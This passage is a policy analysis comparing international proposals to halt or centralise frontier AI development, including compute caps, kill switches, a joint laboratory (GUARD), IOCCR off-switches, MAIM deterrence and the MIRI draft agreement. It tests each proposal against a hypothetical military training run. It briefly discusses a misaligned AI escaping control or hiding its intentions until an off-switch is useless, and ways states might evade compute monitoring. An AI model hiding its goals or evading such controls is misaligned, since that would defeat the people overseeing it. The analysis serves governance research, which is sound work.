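*Taking control*, which Miotti and Wasil wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, combines the consortium with a compute cap. The consortium would be both a laboratory and a regulator, and it would set and revise a moratorium threshold and a danger threshold like the treaty's. Above the moratorium threshold, "no one" except the consortium could develop AI systems. Between the two thresholds, companies could proceed if they convinced regulators that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. The consortium would not regulate systems below the danger threshold.

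"No one" presumably includes militaries, although the paper never mentions them. The rule for the middle band is less clear because it refers to what "companies" may do. A ministry could argue that the rule doesn't apply to government laboratories, while critics could reply that it gives permission only to companies.

The consortium would also maintain a "kill switch", a system of detection, alarms and contacts that would let world leaders quickly stop a training run or withdraw a model. Regulators would hold regular drills. In the national version, officials would contact the developer or the company supplying its computers. If the developer were the army, one part of the government would be giving orders to another, and the paper does not discuss which would prevail.

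A body that both sets the limit and does all the research above it has a conflict of interest. It might judge its own systems leniently, or keep the limit low to protect its monopoly. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those functions between two agencies in 1974. Miotti and Wasil do not propose a similar separation.

Their timetable called for one major country to adopt a national cap first and for most of the major AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but neither happened. They suggested that the American or British executive could impose the national cap by order. An American president could apply such an order to the armed forces without waiting for Congress, but could just as easily exempt them. ControlAI's later plan keeps the single permitted laboratory and calls it GUARD.

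### A ministry that trains outside the consortium

If the defence ministry in the test case belongs to a member state, its run is illegal under MAGIC. But the ministry owns its cluster, so no cloud provider can block the run. The other members would have to discover it themselves, and the paper gives them no procedure for responding. They could stop selling chips to that state, but the ministry already has its 100,000 chips and needs them for less than twelve days.

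A cloud provider would have to refuse the job if a contractor tried to rent machines for it, but a contractor working in a military data center would escape this control, as the ministry does. A ministry in a non-member state would not be breaking any commitment, although its government would face export controls and, according to *Taking control*, perhaps sanctions.

The MAGIC paper doesn't settle whether its restrictions would cover the sonar model. It says that narrow systems for purposes such as medical imaging and fraud detection would remain unaffected, but its threshold makes no exception for them. The paper probably assumes that narrow models will stay small. A navy with a very large one would cite the statement that narrow systems are unaffected.

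### The objection to any exempt builder

A commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum with many members who work on AI risk, opposed any exception to the compute cap treaty for an international body. The commenter wrote that a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, so the AI would escape and take over whoever built it, however much security surrounded it.

The commenter also argued that countries will want to cross a limit for their own critical projects if it is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, while the consortium itself should not cross a limit so high that doing so might be disastrous. The commenter thought the public could accept a limit with no exceptions, but not a promise that a more responsible group would handle the danger. Yudkowsky had likewise called for a worldwide moratorium with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries" in *Pausing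 AI Developments Isn't Enough* in March 2023.

The dilemma leaves out a middle range in which the risk depends on how carefully people work. A training run somewhat above the limit might be safe if one team does it and tests at every step, but dangerous if twenty teams are rushing. MAGIC's first task, rebuilding existing capabilities in a safer form, belongs in this range. Developers have trained many models above 10^24 FLOP since 2023 without a catastrophe, so the range seems to exist at that level. But the Pentagon's use of commercial frontier models suggests that the commenter was right about what countries do when a limit is low.

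People may accept unequal rules. Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it exempts five states from its ban on nuclear weapons. Many of the other members resent this arrangement, but they have mostly kept to it.

### Would one project end the race?

The best argument for a single project is that, with no rivals, it would lose only time by stopping to investigate a strange test result. A company or an army that did the same might lose its lead. This argument does not depend on the project's scientists being wiser than anyone else's. If every member state also receives the results, each has less reason to pay for a program of its own.

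Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that putting frontier training in one cluster under several decision-makers would probably make it safer and less prone to misuse. Belfield envisions a partnership of companies and allied governments led by the United States. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues for a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Such a coalition might have a larger lead than an American government project, which would give it more room to pause and put it under less pressure to develop dangerous military applications.

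The reply shows why one project may be safer than several, but the LessWrong commenter was comparing one project with none. Having time to stop helps only if the project's staff notice a problem and can contain the model while they decide what to do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of the conditions under which a halt might end, says that a global project addresses AI risk only indirectly, by providing resources for preparedness research. If the consortium has no method that can control AGI, removing its rivals does not solve the problem.

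But a total ban on large training runs also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because smaller runs can then produce the same capabilities. If states learn nothing in the meantime, they will be no better prepared when the ban fails. A consortium could do research during the halt. Much of that research could be done on models below the threshold, however, so this is a stronger argument for a joint safety laboratory than for letting the consortium build AGI.

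It is also doubtful that states would give up their own programs. They would need to believe that no other member could take over the joint program, and the MAGIC paper gives them little basis for that belief because it has no voting rules. Under Forethought's much more specific design, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, and votes would be proportional to equity. The other founding members, all US allies, would hold 15% between them. Together the founders would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds required for major decisions. China could join and buy a share, but the founders could outvote it on everything.

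Forethought adds checks on the United States. Half of the computing capacity would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. These checks might reassure Canada or Japan, but a Chinese general would more likely see an American project with foreign investors, and a reason to keep a Chinese one. The limit is also loose, because members would need the project's approval only for models above 10^27 FLOP. The ministry could therefore complete its run of 10^26 FLOP without approval.

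A state without its own program would depend more on the consortium as the consortium's lead grew. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single signatory. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. An army might keep a hidden program to guard against that outcome, even if it trusted the consortium's scientists. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a 2026 proposal that would instead let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no project gains an overwhelming lead.

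In 1946 the United States proposed a similar bargain, the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, despite the promise of shared benefits, and continued with its own program. A consortium for AI would also have to persuade the country that is behind to stop first, or at least at the same time as the country that is ahead.

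### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that states will not stop voluntarily. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They liken a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory modeled on the European particle physics center, to the Baruch Plan, and note that policymakers have shown less interest in such a laboratory than in a national project.

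"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on a threat instead of a promise. It calls this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, by means ranging from covert interference to open military attack. The prospect of sabotage should deter each state from trying. According to the paper, the threat already exists in practice because large AI projects are hard to protect. The paper recommends that governments make it more stable by stating in advance what would provoke a response, keeping data centers away from cities, and allowing inspections. Rivals might even share control of an off-switch.

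In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates the underlying forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops ASI alone, and will therefore use force to prevent it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that adversaries might attack the United States because they believe AI will give it the power to threaten their survival, even if it never does. They propose that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

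MAIM contains no rule for a ministry to obey, so it is not a halt and does not fit any of the four classes. It would still affect military programs more than most treaties do, because a rival deciding whether to act would care about what a project could do, and an army's project would probably look more threatening than a company's.

But the threat works only against programs that rivals can detect and reach, and only if those rivals are strong enough to carry it out. It is also aimed at a state that tries to pull ahead, so two armies could build increasingly dangerous systems at the same speed, each satisfied that the other had no lead, and either could lose control of its own. The ministry's run in the test case would probably go ahead without interference, since a single model of 10^26 FLOP is hardly a bid for world dominance in 2026.

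### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a plan from 2026, proposes a new body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), that would gather most of the world's frontier computing capacity into a few secure sites. Research above a compute threshold could take place only under its supervision. Member states would keep the means to shut the sites down, so that they could stop the organization as well as each other.

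The IOCCR is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed French and West German heavy industry under a common authority a few years after the Second World War. The IOCCR would start with a strong executive that a parliament could dismiss. A large minority of member states could vote to pause AI progress even if the executive wanted to continue. Over time, states would regain control of more computing capacity, which they could use to run the organization's models for purposes it had approved and could monitor. The IOCCR proposal describes governance in far more detail than the MAGIC paper does.

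If a member broke the rules, the IOCCR could cut off its access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing capacity in general. The members would also have an off-switch built into the computing infrastructure. The plan suggests that activating it would require about 30% of members, possibly more. In extreme cases, a state with the necessary forces could attack a computing site by itself. The plan would put the sites in remote areas to limit harm to civilians.

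The off-switch partly answers the LessWrong objection, since an international project is less dangerous if many governments can stop it without its consent. But those governments must first recognize the danger, and a misaligned system might hide its intentions until the switch no longer mattered. The low threshold for using the switch also has a political drawback. If every member counts equally, twelve states with no large data centers could turn off machines on which the United States and China depended, and the plan does not specify who could turn them back on.

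The published summary, which takes precedence over a longer draft, does not list military programs among the activities that must stop. But its rule applies to all research above the threshold, and it discusses what to do if a state defies the organization by keeping hardware on its own territory, so military programs are clearly within its scope. Like MAGIC, the plan exempts one international body and applies to everyone else.

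The proposal does not bar military use. The IOCCR would use its most advanced safe systems to speed up work on cyber-defense, biological defense and "defense-dominant military technologies", meaning weapons that help a defender more than an attacker. States could apply to use its models for other purposes, and the summary does not specify whether a military purpose could qualify. A secret military purpose could not, because the organization would monitor everything its systems did in the outside world and share the resulting technical knowledge among the members. Armies may therefore see little point in using the models to develop weapons, since their rivals would learn about them at once.

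### Falling thresholds and small clusters

Under both MAGIC and the 2026 plan, the compute threshold falls as algorithms improve. According to the 2026 plan, more efficient training alone yields roughly three times as much capability from the same computation each year. To keep blocking the models that 10^24 FLOP could produce in October 2023, the limit three years later would have to be

10^24 FLOP ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

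At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, 43 H100-equivalents could complete a run of that size in ten days. Excluding cooling, they would draw about 30 kilowatts, compared with 70 megawatts for the ministry's cluster. An army could put them in an ordinary office building's server room.

Larger models have since been used safely, which suggests that 10^24 FLOP was too cautious. If so, the limit need not fall that far. But wherever the parties set it, a limit tied to capability will eventually fall low enough to cover clusters that nobody can detect from outside. The 2026 plan handles this better than MAGIC because it would track chips from the factory onward instead of relying on cloud providers. It would still have to find the chips that militaries bought before the tracking began.

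### Can the members stop the run in time?

Under the 2026 plan, the ministry would probably be in breach before its training run began, because the IOCCR is supposed to take over sites such as a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The plan gives no figure for its threshold, but one that allowed 10^26 FLOP would leave much of the frontier outside the IOCCR's control. The ministry's lawful option would be to ask the IOCCR for access to one of its own models and explain its intended use.

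If the ministry went ahead anyway, the other members would have less than twelve days to respond. Losing access to the IOCCR's models would hurt the state's economy but would not stop a cluster the ministry already controlled. The off-switch would work only if it were built into the chips, and chips made before the agreement probably would not have it. Otherwise, the members would have to let the run finish or use force against a state that might have nuclear weapons.

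The 2026 plan's author expects deterrence to prevent such a situation. European governments would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development they would treat as a threat, and would respond in steps, starting with measures such as trade restrictions. The idea comes from Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation*, which argues that states can use strategic pressure to overcome obstacles to a mutually beneficial deal rather than to extract concessions. A government under such pressure might not see the difference. The plan's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

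Working for a government ministry would not exempt a contractor from the rule, because the rule depends on where the computation takes place and how large it is. A contractor that also had civilian business would have more to lose if it were cut off from the consortium's models and machines.

The sonar model raises the most concern here, although it is the least likely of the three to escape human control. The plan describes rapid progress in anti-submarine warfare as a threat to the British and French nuclear forces, which rely heavily on submarines staying hidden. A model that found those submarines could make both countries fear losing their ability to retaliate, and the plan relies on the same countries to enforce the rules. The ministry could argue that locating enemy submarines is defensive, and the IOCCR would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

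## A Narrow Path: national bans, a treaty and one international laboratory

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Under the plan, each country would ban the most dangerous AI capabilities and license large training runs, and an international agency would check that countries did so. A joint laboratory called GUARD would be allowed to develop more advanced AI than anyone else.

A Narrow Path belongs among the proposals that allow a sanctioned exception, because it would create GUARD, an international laboratory. It is less clear how far the plan's other rules bind militaries, because ControlAI has explained them in several documents that name governments in some passages and only companies in others.

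### Three phases

Phase 0, "Safety", consists of laws and institutions that countries would adopt immediately so that no one develops ASI for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers would learn to measure and predict machine intelligence and then build powerful AI that stays under human control.

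Miotti explained the 20-year figure in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from the month the plan came out. The figure is partly a way for the drafters to test whether each set of measures would hold that long. Miotti also thought governments would need much of the time to build new institutions. The plan's estimate for the arrival of ASI was three to 15 years.

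Other AI development would continue in the meantime, and Miotti expected it to automate most labor even without ASI. So defence ministries could probably keep the commercial models they already use, which the 2023 treaty would have taken away.

### Four prohibitions

Phase 0 bans certain capabilities whatever the size of the model. There are four in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief for governments in general:

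- No superintelligent AIs: a system must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- No unbounded AIs: nobody should develop or deploy a system without a safety case showing that the AI won't use the capabilities that cause concern.
- No environmental breakout: a system must not be able to escape its designated environment, or to reach outside networks in ways that the regulator considers unsafe.
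- No AIs improving AIs: AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that people did not write directly.

These rules describe systems but don't specify who must obey. A ban on a kind of system ought to cover an army's as well as a company's, but the enforcement provisions suggest that ControlAI had companies in mind. Its regulator would ensure that "companies" above certain thresholds followed safety rules, and could take away a developer's licenses, delete its models and pursue it criminally. The full plan would also let regulators fire teams, dissolve a company and auction its assets, but no regulator could dissolve an army.

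The brief mentions governments only as regulators and as participants in AI summits. It does not mention armed forces or state programs, and it contains no exception for defence or national security.

If the breakout rule did apply to armed forces, it could bar them from using a whole type of weapon. An AI system for attacking enemy networks has to enter outside systems. If the regulator judged such access unsafe, ControlAI would forbid it "even with authorisation", so a general's order would not make it legal.

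One LessWrong reader objected that the ban on AIs improving AIs added little safety and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. One of the plan's authors replied that the ban applied only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimization, and not to code that people write. That would leave most software alone. According to a further comment, nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, seems to fit the definition. Any large model that a defence ministry trained would fit it too. If the ministry's engineers let an AI assistant write part of the training code, the ministry might break this ban even if the model complied with the plan's other rules.

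### Licenses above two thresholds

The other half of Phase 0 is a licensing system, for which the brief gives figures.

| License | Who needs one | Would a defence ministry need one? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | AI developers planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, if a ministry counts as an "AI developer" |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centers above 10^17 FLOP per second | Probably, since a military data center is still a data center |
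| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Yes for a military edition of a commercial model, if the ministry or its supplier counts as a "developer" |

To get a training license, a developer would have to present a plan for managing risks, including a way to shut down a model that posed unacceptable ones. Holders of a compute license would track their hardware and identify their customers. The compute threshold is low, at about 100 H100-equivalents working at the speed assumed in the test case. A data center just below it would need

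10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP per second = 10^8 seconds,

or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. A site small enough to escape the compute license would therefore be nearly useless for a run that required a training license.

The application license could cause the most trouble for armed forces, because they adapt commercial models more often than they train their own. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which sets out an American version of the scheme, would require applicants to declare the purpose and sector of the application. A ministry may consider the purpose secret, but the letter has no special procedure for classified work, such as having cleared officials handle the applications.

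### "Private person, company, or government"

ControlAI sent this letter to the White House science office in March 2025, while the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan. The letter is more explicit about ASI than the brief. In it, ControlAI argues that "no private person, company, or government" should seek to develop or deploy ASI, which expressly covers governments and therefore their armies. ControlAI also proposes an international deal in which countries such as France and China would accept American safety standards and impose equivalent regulations on "their own companies and governments".

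ControlAI again describes the licensing regulator as one that supervises companies. A Chinese negotiator could object that the letter asks foreign governments to regulate themselves while the American agency deals with private firms. But the word "equivalent" suggests that the American rule would cover the government too, because China could hardly owe an equivalent rule for its own government if the United States had none. Congress would still have to write the American rule, and a bill that copied the letter's licensing language might leave the Pentagon out by accident.

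Under the letter's proposal, the regulator's board would consult the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the regulator could support their analysis of AI risks. But ControlAI advises against placing the regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence community, because legal restrictions on their dealings with Americans would make it hard to work with AI companies. Following this advice would also keep the Pentagon from regulating itself, although ControlAI's reason is unrelated to military programs.

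The letter does not exempt defence. But ControlAI expects "tool" or "narrow" AI to serve national security, so it is not trying to keep AI out of the armed forces.

### The ministry applies for a license

The defence ministry's cluster runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, a thousand times the level that requires a compute license. Its training run passes 10^25 FLOP after about 28 hours and ends at 10^26 FLOP. If the licensing rules cover ministries, the ministry needs both a compute license and a training license before the run starts.

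With those licenses, the run could be legal. The regulator could approve it if the ministry showed that the model would stay within known bounds and below human level at general tasks, whereas Miotti and Wasil's treaty would stop the run within three hours. Miotti also told the Future of Life Institute that the plan has a test for models that are more capable than their computation would suggest. Officials would compare a system with remote workers, and one that outperformed them would count as having crossed a compute threshold. The test requires access to the model, which a ministry could refuse if the law did not clearly bind it.

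A ministry that thought the rules covered only companies might not apply for any license. It would then face only the ban on ASI, and could argue that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is well short of ASI.

In the contractor variant, the company is clearly a developer and needs a training license. Neither document exempts classified work, so a military contract would not remove this requirement. The regulator would need staff with security clearances to judge the application. If the regulator's demands conflicted with a secrecy agreement, the contractor would probably ask the ministry to resolve the conflict.

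The sonar model should get its license most easily. In the interview, Miotti's examples of safely bounded systems were a network that looks for cancer in medical images and AlphaFold, which can only produce protein structures. A model that takes in sonar recordings and reports submarines is bounded in much the same way. It would still need a training license, because that requirement depends only on the amount of computation used.

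In an emergency, the plan relies on the cloud provider or the developer to shut a model down. A reader on LessWrong worried that a company might hesitate because a shutdown would be costly, and suggested giving the regulator the power to do it. The reader later concluded that the plan's hardware controls were probably meant to provide that power once they were widespread. In the ministry's case, the developer also operates the machines, and it might have military as well as financial reasons to hesitate.

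### The commission and its inspectors

Phase 1 would create an International AI Safety Commission, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Miotti said in the Future of Life Institute interview that the commission would monitor stocks of computing hardware and check that each country licensed AI developers and enforced the safety conditions. Countries could also check on one another.

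The IAEA inspects nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons, but it has no authority over the weapons programs of the five recognized nuclear states. An AI commission closely modeled on it would have no authority over the militaries most able to build ASI. Miotti wants the major powers to verify each other's compliance, so the commission would need inspection rights in their military data centers that the IAEA has never had in their weapons laboratories.

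The plan would also cap the computing power of each data center, separately from any limit on a training run. Miotti compares this to nuclear breakout time, the time a state needs to build a bomb once it decides to break the rules. A government that wanted a forbidden model would have to smuggle in extra chips, and even then the training should take years.

How much warning this gives depends on the cap, which Miotti called "pretty high". At 10^20 FLOP per second, a cluster like the ministry's could do 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. A cap at that level would give two years' warning of a run that large, but less than twelve days' warning of the ministry's much smaller one. If the parties wanted a run of 10^26 FLOP to take two years, they would have to set the cap at

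10^26 FLOP ÷ (6.3 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

which is about 1,600 H100-equivalents. Many commercial data centers are far larger.

A state could also cheat by dividing a training run among many sites. Miotti replied that slow connections make this inefficient, and that treaty members could impose sanctions on a state that tried. An army's existing closed sites and private networks would help, but 63 clusters of 1,600 chips would still have to exchange data constantly.

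Miotti's preferred long-term solution is a chip that can prove whether a training run has a valid license and how much computation it has used. In *A Narrow Path*'s first year, this was mostly a hope. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI rated the technological readiness of the tools that various halt plans would need. They gave hardware-enabled monitoring of AI chips a low rating, meaning that it lacks even a working prototype. They gave high ratings to tracking chip shipments, periodic inspections of data centers, whistleblowing and espionage. Because inspectors need an army's consent to enter its data centers, other states might, in the early years, learn more about a military program from their own intelligence services than from the commission.

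### What GUARD may do

GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would be a joint laboratory based on the idea of a CERN for AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti said that it would take on some of the riskiest and potentially most beneficial AI development, under security as strict as that for national secrets. It could do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to, but Miotti wants it to produce powerful AI tools, not ASI.

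That comparison with private companies leaves out state laboratories. A defence ministry could argue that it is neither GUARD nor a company, so the limit on companies does not apply to it. But the comparison comes from an interview, not a treaty text, and exempting armies would make little sense given Miotti's reason for having GUARD. The laboratory is meant to relieve competitive pressure, so that no country moves ahead alone and crosses the line to ASI by accident or on purpose, and an exempt army would keep up that pressure.

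Miotti describes GUARD and the commission as separate bodies, with GUARD doing research and the commission monitoring. This separation reduces the conflict of interest in *Taking control*, provided the same governments do not appoint the same people to both.

The member states would run GUARD jointly. Miotti acknowledged that whoever controlled such technology would have enormous economic and military power, and wanted GUARD to guarantee that no single power took it for itself. Such a guarantee depends on the rules for voting and appointments, and in Forethought's design those rules favored one side.

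GUARD would share its results with the signatory states after proving them safe. The interviewer asked whether a country such as Nigeria could count on this, since many advances would have both good and bad uses. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a danger even with AI that people could fully control. A more powerful AlphaFold, for example, might help someone design new pathogens. GUARD might therefore release some work only to the governments of participating countries.

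Under that restriction, a government that received a dangerous tool could give it to its military unless the treaty forbade this, while hospitals and companies might never get it. A member state could close its own military program and still expect military benefits from GUARD, as it could under MAGIC. But its rivals would receive the same tools, so no army would gain an advantage.

### A cluster too large to be legal

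Under Phase 1, the ministry might be in breach before it trained anything, because the cluster itself would be illegal if the treaty capped data centers well below 100,000 H100-equivalents. Other states would then have longer than twelve days to object, since a site that size takes months to build. If the cap were higher, the cluster would be legal, and members would have to find out what it was computing.

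Suppose the treaty allows only GUARD to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The ministry could then propose its model to GUARD or give it up. If it trained the model anyway, the members could sanction its government, but Miotti's account of the plan includes no way to stop a run in progress without special chips or the state's cooperation. The same would apply to the contractor, since the commission would hold the state responsible for enforcing the rules on both.

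The navy would have a harder choice with its sonar model. The model would be safe by the plan's own standards, but a cap on data centers applies regardless of purpose. Sending the project to GUARD could mean showing submarine recordings to scientists from rival countries, so the navy might prefer a smaller model.

A ministry in a country outside the treaty would have no obligations to the commission. Miotti proposed that members impose sanctions on countries that did not follow the system and offer them a share of GUARD's results if they joined. If states do not cooperate, the result could be war. Miotti argued that one state would eventually have to force the others to stop, and that forcing a nuclear power is very dangerous.

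### Could the plan survive a state that cheats?

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that earlier bans had worked, giving the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the rejection of human cloning as examples. He conceded that there had been some defections. The convention is a poor example for state programs, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program for years after joining, and the convention has no inspectorate that might have caught it.

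In June 2025, ControlAI and the AI safety research group Apart Research invited participants in a short research sprint to red-team the plan, or look for weaknesses in it. In one entry, *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) reviewed all six Phase 0 policies and concluded that states would need more incentives to sign the treaty. Giftson T also criticized the plan for not preparing for rare, extreme events, and proposed oversight starting with chip manufacturing.

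*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators independent enough from politicians to shut down a project. Another participant thought this unrealistic in China, a one-party state where regulators follow the leadership, and cited the cancellation of Ant Group's stock market listing in 2020, after its founder had criticized the country's financial regulation. The critic considered competence and transparency more realistic goals, and pointed to the precedent of China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the Party.

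That precedent applies to power stations, but China does not let the IAEA inspect its nuclear weapons program. A regulator that can't defy China's leadership over a company's stock listing is even less likely to defy it over a military AI training run. American regulators have more independence, but ordering the Pentagon to stop a secret project during a crisis would severely test it.

The critic also warned that local officials might protect a favored laboratory. In the 2010s, officials in the smog-affected provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. This seems less of a problem for military work, which the central leadership controls directly. A much bigger problem is that the leadership itself could decide to cheat. In the critic's scenario, China signs while it still depends on foreign chips, learns to make advanced chips itself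 at scale, and then secretly develops systems that skirt the treaty. The United States does the same, and the treaty collapses.

The critic objects that *A Narrow Path* leaves this problem to Phase 1, after the treaty system is in place. To keep states from leaving, the essay recommends strong sanctions from the start and rewards for members: roles in GUARD, access to advanced chips with built-in safeguards, and exclusive use of the best safety-tested models. Those rewards might appeal to an economy ministry, but a general who expected war would compare them with a secret program that no rival could inspect or share. The essay does not regard China as hopeless, and suggests that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be the larger obstacle. ControlAI's Dave Kasten gave feedback on the critic's draft.

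### ControlAI's demand in 2026

By 2026 ControlAI was campaigning for a simpler plan. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) calls on the United States to prohibit ASI at home and adopt a policy of preventing it worldwide. Other countries would join an international agreement that required each member to prevent ASI development within its borders. If anyone outside the agreement tried to develop ASI, members could respond with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

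Neither the article nor the 2025 letter mentions GUARD or any other joint laboratory. This does not show that ControlAI has abandoned the idea, since a short article has little room for a plan's second phase. But a reader who knew only the 2026 demand would take it for a ban without exceptions. In that form it belongs under general coverage, because it requires states to prevent a result regardless of who causes it. Miotti also writes that no country has an interest in any actor, "including itself", developing such a system.

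Without GUARD, a government has less to gain from joining, but it no longer has to worry about who controls the laboratory. The ban also covers only ASI, so it may not apply to the ministry's run. The article proposes no compute threshold, and the ministry could say that its model, or its contractor's, was nowhere near ASI. The sonar model would clearly be legal. Much would depend on how the treaty defined ASI and who could examine a military model before it reached that level.

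The word "domestically" in the article also excludes work an army does in a rented data center abroad, which a duty to abstain would cover. Members could still treat the host country as an outsider to be deterred.

Miotti argues that states can monitor a ban because the industry behind advanced AI is large and concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and satellites can see the data centers. For now, armies depend on the same factories. Miotti expects the resources needed for ASI to shrink, possibly within a few years, until nobody can monitor them.

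The article opens with Miotti quoting the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours. Miotti takes this as a sign of how much worse ASI would be, but a defence ministry might see it as a reason to build such a model before its enemies do.

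## The MIRI draft agreement: a ban that binds governments, with special rules for military sites

The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 (Scher et al.) would stop large training runs everywhere, in government laboratories as well as in companies, and let states keep using existing AI models. It includes no equivalent of GUARD or MAGIC. No article exempts armed forces, but the United States and China could each veto searches for hidden data centers, including any on their own territory.

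The second version, dated 17 November 2025, has fifteen articles with notes by the drafters. The articles use the word "military" only in Article XII, which is about attacks on AI facilities. The notes, which explain the articles but would not be binding, mention military data centers. The agreement therefore counts as general coverage, because it would bind states without naming their armies.

### What each state promises

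In Article I, each party promises that it "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" ASI "by any means". It must also prevent ASI development within its borders and jurisdiction. The promise about its own conduct has no territorial limit, so it covers an army that rents a data center abroad. Its wording also avoids the ambiguity of "prohibit" in Miotti and Wasil's treaty.

Article II defines ASI as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", and Article II presumes that any unauthorized development beyond the training limits is aimed at creating ASI. A ministry that exceeded the limits therefore could not defend itself by claiming that its model was nowhere near ASI or was meant for something else.

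Article IV requires states to abstain from banned training runs and to prevent them, and Article VIII does the same for banned research. The research restrictions mainly cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but they extend to better AI chips and to methods of training outside monitored sites. Article VIII also bars states from funding, procuring or hosting banned research, so a defence research agency could not get around the ban by paying a foreign university. Article IV has no similar clause on paying for a training run. A government that hired a company outside the coalition to train a model might argue that it had not "conducted" the run, but the phrase "by any means" in Article I would probably defeat that argument.

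Some of the restricted research would stay legal under supervision. Each state would have to make this "controlled" research available to a review division with a representative from every member state, and Article VIII contains no separate procedure for classified work. An army laboratory that studied a controlled topic might therefore have to show its results to rival states. Article IX, which does not exempt military laboratories, also suggests that the United States and China could place auditors in high-risk organizations and interview researchers, with the researcher's home state observing.

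### Limits on training and on chips

The limits depend on whether a developer is training a new model or giving an existing one further training (post-training).

| Computation in the run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Legal without approval | Legal without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
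| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Illegal |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal | Illegal |

The limit on further training is stricter because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these models are free to download. The drafters thought it impossible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop large modifications.

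The agreement counts the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit training run therefore counts in full, which closes the loophole in Miotti and Wasil's definition of FLOP.

Before a training run in the monitored range, the state must give the code and an estimate of the computation to the agreement's expert staff, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). It must also let the CTB examine the training data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. The CTB can request copies of the unfinished model and order a pause.

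These rules could reach the Pentagon's reported plan to train military versions of commercial models on classified data. If a run took more than 10^22 FLOP, a Chinese official would have to approve it inside an American military data center. An American general would probably find this intolerable, even with the draft's safeguards for classified training data. CTB staff would view the data under supervision, with a log of who had seen what, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices away.

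Many adaptations would fit below the limit, however. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens would therefore take

6 × 10^11 parameters × 10^10 tokens = 6 × 10^21 FLOP,

where the first factor is six operations times 100 billion parameters. That is just over half the monitoring limit, and 10 billion tokens is roughly the text of 75,000 books. An army could adapt a large model to a great deal of its own material without asking anyone. The agreement also does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together, so a ministry might try to stay below the limit by dividing a long run into short ones.

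The limit on chips affects armies more directly. Within 120 days, each state must place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a facility declared to the CTB. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The state must provide a register of each cluster's location, its chips and the connections between them, and update it every 90 days. It must also get CTB approval before moving AI chips. The rule applies to all clusters in a state's jurisdiction, so governments would have to disclose where their armed forces keep clusters above this size. The 1991 START treaty set a precedent by having the United States and the Soviet Union exchange the coordinates of their strategic arms.

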